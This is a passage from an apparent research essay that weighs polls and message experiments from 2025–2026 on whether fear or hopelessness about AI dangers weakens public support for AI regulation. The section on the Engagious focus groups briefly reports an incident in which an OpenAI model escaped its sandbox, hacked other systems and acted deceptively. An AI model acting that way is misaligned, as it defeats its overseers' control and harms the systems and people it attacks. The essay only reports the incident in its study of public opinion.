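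Little is known about how long these effects last. Of the 24 experiments on hope that Geiger and colleagues collected, 21 measured engagement immediately afterwards and only three measured it later. Fear that makes someone willing to sign a petition may fade within hours, and so may despair. Bilén's trial includes a follow-up wave, which should show whether anything participants learned still affects their views after the survey.

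## What polls show about fear, powerlessness and demand for AI rules

By the autumn of 2026, polls showed that most Americans feared what AI might do, most wanted the government to restrain it, and most doubted that the government would. These results count against the simple claim that frightened or doubtful people stop asking for laws. They are weaker evidence about people who think nothing would work, because most of the questions are about whether the government should or will act, and a hopeless person can answer those the same way as a hopeful one.

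### Fear and support in the same poll

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

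These totals limit how many frightened people could have rejected the standards. Of every 100 adults, 73 were worried about human survival and 14 did not support the standards. Even if all 14 were worried, 59 of the 73 worried adults, or 81%, must have supported the standards. By the same reasoning, at least 63% of the very concerned supported them. The true shares are probably higher, since some of the 14 presumably think AI is harmless.

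People can be very concerned about human extinction from AI even if they put the chance at only 2%, though. When The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, only 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a September poll by Politico in which most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity. The change in wording from "likely" to "could" may not explain the whole difference, because new warnings about AI came out between June and September.

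Many supporters of safety rules also have other dangers in mind. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults what kind of AI first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Someone who has lost hope of preventing extinction can still want rules about chatbots and privacy, and a pollster who asks about "regulating AI" will count them as a supporter.

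Most people do not favour the most drastic measures. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September, concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

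According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to both no regulation and a ban. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it had an interest in the result. The preference suggests that most voters still expect safeguards to achieve something, since someone who thinks ordinary safeguards are useless has no reason to pick them over a ban. But people also tend to favor the middle option when a pollster offers one.

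British polls show similar results. In a King's College London survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026, 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid it and 24% thought it positive for humanity. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* found that 85% of Britons wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and that only 10% had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines.

### What has changed since 2023

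If years of warnings had made people give up, demand for rules should have fallen as fear rose. Several pollsters have repeated the same questions over time, so this can be checked. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, with September 2026. Pew Research Center asks every year whether AI makes people feel more concerned or more excited. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) does something similar in Australia, and Quinnipiac University had already asked Americans some of its questions in April 2025 and March 2026.

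| Answer | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, US liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, US conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits, Australians (Lowy Institute) | 52% (2024) | 64% (2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI, Americans (Pew Research Center) | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
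| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life, Americans (Quinnipiac University) | 44% (April 2025) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI, Americans (Quinnipiac University) | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |

Fear of extinction grew almost entirely among liberals. In 2023 they were slightly less worried than conservatives, but by 2026 they were 17 points more worried. Americans also gained new reasons to dislike AI during those years. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Unease has not risen steadily, though. Gallup found that attitudes towards AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults.

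Demand for regulation did not fall in any of these series. Quinnipiac's five-point rise is only slightly larger than sampling error could produce, but a fall large enough to support the claim that hopelessness reduces demand would have shown up.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more precise because it surveyed the same people twice. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, asked American adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March, 65% said too little, and in June and July 68% did. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the share rose by 3.4 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 7.1. This suggests that apathy grew little, if at all, over those four months, though that is a short period.

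The same survey shows that demand for AI rules depends only loosely on fear. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to do the country more harm than good over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 71% of the non-users and 63% of the heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Doubting the government and still wanting rules

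CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 American adults in May, and two-thirds thought government policy would not make sure that people use AI in appropriate ways, including 20% who were certain it would not. In Pew's February poll, only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively, while 67% had little or none, up from 62% in August 2024.

If this kind of doubt made people stop wanting rules, the more doubtful party should want fewer of them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) breaks down responses to Pew's polling by party, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports support for strict regulation in both parties.

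| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government policy will not ensure appropriate use of AI (CBS News, May 2026) | 80% | 47% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively (Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026) | 74% | 61% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June and July 2026) | 80% | 58% |
| AI should be strictly regulated (Rutgers University, 2026) | 62% | 57% |

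Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think policy will fail, and also more likely to think the government has regulated too little. If 80% of Democrats hold each view, at least 60% must hold both, provided that CBS and Annenberg reached similar Democrats. At least three-quarters of the Democrats who expect policy to fail therefore want more regulation. The Republican figures are too low for the same calculation to guarantee much overlap.

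The doubt probably has more to do with who is in power than with regulation itself. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats without confidence in the government rose by 20 points between August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026, when Donald Trump was. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Few people would change their minds about whether a safety test works because a different party won the White House. Democrats who have no confidence in the government under Trump may have much more under his successor.

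The CBS question is about what the government will do, so it mostly measures "constructive doubt", which was associated with more support for policy in Marlon's climate survey. Pew's question is harder to classify, because someone with no confidence that Washington can regulate AI "effectively" may think officials are incompetent, lobbyists are too strong or no law could control the technology.

The pattern also disappears when one compares age groups instead of parties. Adults under 30 were the least likely to expect government policy to fail (61% in the CBS poll, against 73% of those aged 45 to 64), but the most likely to tell Annenberg that the government had done too little (74%, against 67% of those aged 50 to 64). The two polls used slightly different age brackets, and Annenberg interviewed only 213 people under 30, so these gaps may be noise. Still, they suggest that party loyalty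 explains much of the link between doubting the government and wanting more rules.

Americans trust AI companies no more than they trust the government. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 59% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In the *p* × *e* calculation, distrust of companies raises the danger a person sees (*p*), while distrust of the government lowers their confidence in a law (*e*). Someone who distrusts both may strongly want a law but expect little from it.

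YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked Britons in September 2026 about their confidence that AI companies can control their models and stop people from using them to hack confidential data. A person with no confidence in the companies could be hopeless or could want an outside inspector. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), from the same month, asked whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect, which measures only perceived risk.

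### Expecting the technology and wanting to restrain it

Campaigners like Harris worry most about the belief that AI is inevitable. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) came closer to measuring this belief than the confidence questions did. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Three-quarters expected companies to develop it, 15% expected something to prevent it, and 10% weren't sure.

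Nearly three-quarters nevertheless supported slow, heavily regulated development. Even if that share were as low as 70%, at least 45% of all adults must both expect expert-level AI and want it heavily regulated, which is 60% of those who expect it. Most people who think the technology is coming have therefore not concluded that rules are pointless.

The result is more about the technology than about a catastrophe, and most people who expect expert-level AI are not hopeless. Many of them may expect it to arrive under good controls. Half of the sample, however, expected companies to build it with minimal safeguards. The figures guarantee only that about 40% of that half wanted heavy regulation, so many of them could in theory have lost hope in regulation.

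Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do and divided them into three groups.

| Score | Expect expert-level AI | Expect something to prevent it | Call extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High (24% of adults) | 86% | 8% | 79% |
| Moderate (61%) | 74% | 16% | 65% |
| Low (15%) | 59% | 26% | 48% |

The people who knew most about AI were the most likely to think it was inevitable and the most worried about extinction. Among them, 26% trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with a fifth of all adults. Yet they were also the strongest supporters of regulation, which suggests that believing AI is dangerous and inevitable is not enough to make people lose interest in rules.

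Knowledge may explain all of these answers, though, and knowledgeable people may also be more interested in politics, which would keep them engaged whatever they expect. People who merely described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge answered differently. A quarter of them expected something to prevent expert-level AI, a larger share than in any other self-rated group, and 46% supported unrestricted development. Some of them were probably enthusiasts, who would see a halt as a threat rather than a source of hope.

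The survey's framing may have raised the demand for caution, because all respondents read before answering that critics warn of significant risks. They also read about the benefits, however, and majorities called benefits such as curing diseases good reasons to develop the technology.

None of these questions measures the kind of powerlessness that Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, described to the Associated Press after its October poll. His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said in Fortune's version of the story, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). He lacks self-efficacy, but the quote doesn't show whether he thinks Congress could control it. A single question about whether "anything can be done" would mix up these two beliefs.

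### A danger few people put first

About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Far fewer people prioritize AI over other issues, with only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll naming it as one of their two most important.

The magazine also reported how the answers overlap, which most polls do not. Extinction by AI seemed likely to 27% of voters, but 25% of all voters thought so and still left AI out of their top two concerns. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen put AI in their top two. Because the published percentages are rounded, the two rates may not differ.

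It is strange to think that AI will probably kill everyone yet rank it behind issues such as prices or immigration. Hopelessness may be one reason, since people tend to name issues they want politicians to deal with, and someone who believes nothing can stop AI may see no point in naming it. But the answer to the extinction question may also be a lightly held opinion, formed only when the pollster asked. Someone who firmly believed it would have changed more than their political priorities. The poll cannot distinguish these explanations, which call for different responses. Hopeless voters need a reason to think a law would work, while the others need to take their own answer seriously.

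Discussing the poll for the magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs said he feared it would take a crisis to make voters care more about AI. His colleague Lakshya Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

Concern about AI does turn into firm opposition when people have something nearby to oppose. Annenberg found that the share of Americans against new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between its two surveys, and the share strongly opposed from 31% to 44%. The share expecting AI to harm the country did not grow over that period. In Quinnipiac's March poll, opponents cited electricity costs (72%), water use (64%) and noise (41%). Neighbours can also fight a data centre at a planning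 meeting, and they sometimes win. This fits the idea that people engage where they believe acting together will work, although rising electricity bills may be enough to explain the opposition.

Diffusion found that Britons who favour AI regulation are more likely to be politically active. As with the climate surveys, the direction of cause is unclear, and people who follow politics may simply have firmer views on most subjects.

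### What a yes leaves out

People sometimes agree with proposals that contradict each other, because saying yes requires no trade-off. In Bryson Gillette's survey, respondents rated several approaches to advanced AI separately. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. Such answers would make the total for "support regulation" higher than the number of people who would choose regulation if they had to give something up for it.

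The format of the question matters as much. Just under two-thirds of Bryson Gillette's respondents supported an immediate pause until developers could prove advanced AI safe. Only 30% in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate their systems' safety. Quinnipiac made people choose one of four options, while Bryson Gillette let them support as many as they liked. The year between the polls and the differences in wording may also have contributed to the gap, but more alarm about AI in 2026 should have raised Quinnipiac's figure.

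Many people also changed their opinions about AI between interviews. When Annenberg asked the same people twice within four months about AI's likely effect on the country, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.64, although the national average hardly changed.

The popular questions are also worded as if the remedy were assured. Quinnipiac asked about *requiring* companies to meet independent standards, as if Congress had passed the rule and the companies obeyed. Someone certain that neither will ever happen can support it as readily as anyone else. Diffusion's wording, "stronger laws to make AI safe", also implies that the laws will work, which gives respondents a high *e* in the *p* × *e* calculation instead of leaving them to estimate it. Even on human control, AP-NORC asked only how important the goal is, so someone with Theusch's outlook could call it extremely important without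 expecting the government to achieve it.

High overall support can hide a sizeable effect of hopelessness even when every answer is sincere. Suppose 16% of Americans are hopeless about AI, the same share who said in 2025 that it was too late to act on global warming, and that hopelessness lowers their support for safety standards from 90% to 70%. A national poll would then show 87% support instead of 90%. That difference is smaller than the 3.3-point margin of error in Quinnipiac's March poll, so nobody could detect it in the total, and 87% is almost exactly what Quinnipiac recorded in September. To find the effect, a pollster would have to compare support for a law among people who think it would work and people who don't.

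## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Researchers have shown thousands of people articles, headlines, speeches and stories about the dangers of AI, then asked how worried they were and whether they wanted the government to intervene. No frightening message in these experiments lowered support for regulation, and several raised it. There is much less evidence about hopelessness, because few of the researchers asked whether people thought a law would work, and apparently none told people that a catastrophe was inevitable.

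### Fear, hope and a new regulator

The most relevant experiment comes from an Oxford master's dissertation. The student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups and gave three of them each a different article about AI. All three articles explained that AI was advancing fast and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article was more optimistic and described promising efforts to reduce them. The mixed article began with fear and ended with hope.

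Participants then rated the risk and said whether they would support a federal agency that regulates AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. They also gave their views on a six-month pause in some AI development and said whether they intended to read or talk about the subject in the next six months.

| Outcome | What the articles did | What seemed to explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
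| Perceived risk | Fear raised it most, then mixed, then hope | Feeling afraid, partly offset because readers found the fear article less credible |
| Support for a federal regulator | All three raised it, with no significant difference between them | Feeling afraid, and belief that regulation would work |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fear raised it most | Feeling afraid raised support, and feeling hopeful lowered it |
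| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Fear and hope both raised it slightly | Any strong emotion |

Readers of the fear article supported a regulator more than people who had read nothing, the opposite of what we would expect if a warning without a remedy made people give up. Support was slightly higher still among readers of the hope article, even though they saw less danger, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The student attributed their support partly to greater confidence that regulation would be effective and partly to the article's greater credibility. In terms of *p* × *e*, the fear article raised *p* more and the hope article raised *e* more, so support for the regulator was about the same. The student concluded that people who want to build support for regulation should focus more on showing that it works than on frightening their readers.

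The advice doesn't apply to a pause, where hope was a drawback. This may be because the hope article described other people already reducing the risk, and readers who believe that have less reason to support stopping AI development for six months. Hornsey and Fielding found something similar with good news about carbon emissions. Sounding hopeful may therefore hurt a group that wants a halt, but not one that wants a new agency.

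The weakness of the fear article, the gloomiest in the experiment, was that people doubted it. Only 9% of its readers gave the risk of an existential catastrophe the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The experiment therefore probably produced few people who were certain of catastrophe and might despair of preventing it.

With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. It could have missed slightly lower support for a regulator among people who read the fear article than among those who read the hope article. The student also wrote just one article for each emotion and admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses. As in Daysh's climate studies, the explanations in the table are less certain than the comparisons between the articles.

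### What audiences said before and after

Other researchers have surveyed the same people twice. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for another 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares reported the audience survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

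The median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change because of how the estimates were recorded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range, so any increase in the median from 50% had to be to at least 70%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. People new to the subject changed their estimates the most.

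| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, so their answers measure *p*. Suppose someone thought before the talk that a law would halve the risk. On the average figures, the law would be worth less to her afterward only if she now thought it would remove less than about 44% of the risk. For the newcomers, the threshold was about 40%. The survey had no question that would have detected such small drops in confidence in the law.

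The share of the 89 respondents who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% before the talk to 85% after it. This is slight evidence that the talk did not cause despair, because people who had just decided that the risk could not be reduced would have had little reason to agree more strongly.

But the survey had no comparison group, and everyone in the audience had chosen to come. Some may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 40 answered only the first survey, and they would include anyone who left early feeling that it was all pointless.

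Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports larger changes from a much shorter text. Wilson had 100 Americans each read one of four explanations of why AI could be catastrophic, which took about three minutes including the questions. Afterwards, 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation, and one person said they were less supportive. The most effective text was a story in which people gradually lose control of AI, the closest of the four to a doom message. None of its 25 readers became less supportive, though the differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance.

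These figures are weak evidence. Wilson recruited 20 of the 100 participants from friends and family, and he didn't measure anyone's views before the reading. He asked people whether the text had changed their minds, and someone who has just read an argument for worrying about AI can easily guess which answer its author wants. *Paper Summary* describes an earlier study that measured views before and after people in the United States and the Netherlands saw media items about extinction risk. That study also had no control group. It found wide support for government regulation among people who had become more aware of the risk.

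### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics of doom messages worry instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

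In one experiment, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, participants remained much more concerned about biased decisions and job losses than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

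These results bear indirectly on the hopelessness claim. People who have lost hope of preventing extinction may have other reasons to want AI rules, and the experiments suggest that frightening headlines leave those reasons intact. The headlines also raised worry about extinction, so people don't simply shut out the thought of it. But worry reflects only *p*, so these results can't show whether the headlines also lowered *e*.

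### The argument from mortality avoidance

Trippenbach and colleagues think that people do shut out the thought of extinction. They rely mainly on terror management theory, which the psychologist Jeff Greenberg and others developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, awareness of death causes deep anxiety, and people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and existing worldview. They play down, avoid or reject reminders of death. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would therefore catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss it.

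Trippenbach's team also offers an explanation for why campaigners fail to notice the problem. People who work on AI safety responded to early warnings of mortal danger by acting, so they expect others to do the same. The team suspects that these campaigners are unusual, and that much of the population may be unable to engage with the message however widely it spreads.

If people dismiss the risk of extinction because they see no way to deal with it, as Witte's model suggests, a convincing remedy should remove their reason for denying it. If terror management theory is right, a remedy might not help much, because the reminder of death is enough to cause the denial.

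Several results in the same paper count against the idea that the thought of death is the obstacle. Trippenbach's team tested messages on six themes, and those about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although both concern death on an enormous scale. Messages about children did very well, and people in focus groups kept bringing up teenagers whose suicides news reports had linked to chatbots. The researchers also discuss nuclear war, which campaigners warned about with some success. They argue that it never seemed abstract to the millions of people who remembered bombed cities in the decades after 1945. That is reasonable, but it implies that people can face the thought of mass death when they can picture it.

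The health experiments support the same conclusion, since warnings that mentioned death still worked. So do the reasons people give for rejecting the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common theme among those who disagreed, at 36%, was that other problems matter more, and climate change was a frequent example. Someone who would rather worry about climate change is not obviously avoiding thoughts of disaster. However, a person who has pushed away a frightening idea may not know it, and would then give another reason.

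People seem to worry more about AI risks they can picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI and rated their concern before and after. Every story raised concern, and stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than stories about groups. The researchers considered whether a single victim makes the danger more vivid or makes it seem more controllable, and found that vividness accounted for the whole difference.

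The American research firm Engagious saw the same thing happen with a real event. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August, in which liberal and conservative men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The first script quoted people who run AI companies, such as Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, to support its warning of future catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

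In the second round, the firm replaced the quotations with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment), hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed possible.

Focus groups are small, the two rounds used different scripts, and Engagious had no control group. But the obstacle was disbelief, as it was for the Oxford student's fear article. Participants in the first round supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the campaign lost one argument for the laws but kept their support.

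### What a ranking leaves out

The best-known evidence that extinction is a poor campaign theme comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and in each one chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Researchers like this method, called maximum difference scaling, because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high scores.

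Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk scored lowest and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, who placed it fourth.

The method only compares the messages with each other. Everyone in the survey saw at least one message, so the scores can't show whether reading about extinction makes people more willing to act than they were before. To illustrate, here are two imaginary sets of results, giving the share of people who would sign a petition after reading each message.

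| | If every message helps | If every message harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No message | 10% | 10% |
| Jobs | 20% | 9% |
| Children | 17% | 7% |
| Existential risk | 13% | 4% |

In the first column, a campaigner who talks about extinction gains signatures, but fewer than she could have. In the second, she loses more than half of her signatures. In both cases, a forced choice would rank jobs first and existential risk last.

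The ranking doesn't measure policy support or hopelessness. Respondents chose the messages they thought most likely to get them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Nobody asked them which laws they favoured or whether they thought those laws would work. Respondents may have passed over the extinction messages because they thought extinction couldn't be stopped, didn't believe in it, or were more worried about everyday problems such as rent. People are also poor judges of which messages move them, as ten Hoor's students were with the gruesome booklets.

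With only three messages per theme, a single message can also strongly affect a theme's average. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero, the middle of the scale. Three differently written extinction messages might have changed that theme's average too, though probably not enough to put it at the top.

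The result that jobs came first is also less useful to campaigners than it looks. In the focus groups, people who cared a great deal about their jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and saw retraining as their own responsibility.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the main results of a trial that avoids some of these problems. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored highest on the resulting index, at 100, followed by job loss at 58 and damage to relationships at 38. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14.

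Messages about extinction ranked last in two countries and with two methods, so the result is hard to dismiss as an accident of wording. The rest of the order is less stable, because messages about jobs ranked first in America but well behind those about the environment in Britain. An index that gives the top message exactly 100 has probably been rescaled. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that the extinction message was a seventh as good at persuading people to act, and the real gap could be wide or narrow.

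The essay concludes that people act on harms that are "specific, local, fightable and immediate". Only "fightable" has to do with hopelessness. Extinction could score low because few people know how they would fight a superintelligence, whereas neighbours know how to fight a data centre. But extinction is not local or immediate either, and few people find it specific, so the low score has at least three other possible causes.

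More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so reading about AI's dangers evidently didn't leave them feeling that signing was useless. But the essay doesn't break the figure down by which harm people read about, so we can't compare those who read about extinction with everyone else, which is the comparison that matters here.

### Speeches about jobs and the petition results

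The largest experiment to measure both policy support and petitions was about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A control group of about 3,300 read no speech, and the others each read one of three short speeches by a fictional politician.

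In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, then promised policies to protect workers. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to protect workers and to promote AI. Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches.

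| Speech | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The economists summarise the experiment by saying that politicising AI reduces political mobilisation, but by politicising they mean exposing people to any of the speeches. Only the optimistic and balanced speeches clearly reduced willingness to sign a petition, so the experiment does not clearly show that campaigning on AI's dangers has this effect. The optimistic speech mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, while the balanced speech mainly reduced support for the optimistic one.

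*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a US experiment with 2,142 people, found that messages stressing AI's environmental benefits made people less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for businesses and households adopting AI. There is more evidence that complacency reduces support for safety laws than that pessimism does.

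The pessimistic speech considerably increased demand for intervention but did not measurably increase willingness to sign. It may even have slightly reduced signatures, since the groups were too small for the experiment to detect a fall of up to about 2.5 points.

Support rose without an increase in action, as the hopelessness claim predicts, but this speech gave readers little reason to despair because the speaker promised to protect them. That promise may explain the result. By Olson's free-rider logic, voters have less reason to sign a petition when a politician has promised to deal with the problem. Uncertainty may also have contributed, at least in the other two groups. Willingness to act fell mostly among people who had answered "don't know", or something equally vague, when the researchers asked beforehand how AI was affecting jobs.

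Support for specific policies on regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly, and in much the same way, after all three speeches, including the optimistic one. The 6.7 points are therefore best read as a stronger feeling that politicians should do something, not as evidence of new supporters for any given law.

The petition results also need careful interpretation because they record what people said they would do. Just under 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3% did. One reason is that the polling company did not allow the Change.org link beside the question, so it appeared on the survey's last screen. The economists couldn't match the signatures to the speeches, so they couldn't measure how any speech affected actual signing. Among the people who did sign, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

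That is far below the quarter who signed in Social Change Lab's trial. The British participants had just read about a harm from AI, in most cases one more alarming than a politician's forecast about jobs. Where the link appeared and how much effort signing took may matter as much as what people read.

Any effect of the speeches had faded about two months later, when Battiston's team questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found that the groups no longer differed in how much intervention they wanted. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, which may have weakened the speeches' influence. Most of the other experiments on AI messages measured opinions only once, minutes after the reading, and share the limits of the one-off climate experiments.

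### The untested difference between preventable and inevitable

No one appears to have published an experiment in which people are randomly told either that an AI catastrophe can be prevented or that it can't, even in 2026, when far more people were hearing warnings than before.

The Oxford dissertation comes closest to testing the effect of hopelessness, because its fear and mixed articles described the same danger but only the mixed article also described efforts to reduce it. Omitting those efforts is a mild treatment, however, because readers of the fear article could think of a remedy themselves, and a question about a federal regulator suggested one. To present doom as inevitable, the student would have had to write that regulators were bound to fail.

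Two other experiments are related but did not measure quite the right things. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) examined whether people's belief in what scientists can achieve together changes how they respond to a message. It measured support for beneficial uses of AI, so it can't show whether people who doubt collective action turn away from safety laws. The registered trial *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which ran in June 2026, randomly assigned people to one of three video conditions and included an index of support for AI regulation among its outcomes. Its only measure of behaviour was whether people signed up to learn new skills, which workers might well do whether or not they had given up on politicians.

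Some focus group participants doubted the remedy, for different reasons. In the August round, some liberals told Engagious that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men feared that if the United States restrained itself, nothing would bind China. All of these are doubts about *e*.

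Participants did not conclude that laws were pointless. Liberals were still receptive to the script's specific measures, which included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives accepted these measures grudgingly, but preferred them to "more regulation" in general. Most of the men who worried about China wanted a binding international agreement, a more ambitious remedy than the one they doubted. However, all of the participants had just heard a script that listed things a government could do.

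## What people did after large-scale warnings

Before AI, nuclear war was the danger most likely to make people fear for the survival of civilisation. In 1980 the American arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand disarmament. That November, voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze measure on the ballot approved it.

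People can evidently fear annihilation and still march against it. But the million who marched were less than half a percent of the American population, and nobody counted the people who stayed home because they thought war was coming whatever they did. Records like these cover real actions on a larger scale than any experiment, but they have no comparison group, because no Americans lived through the same years without the warnings.

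### Before and after *The Day After*

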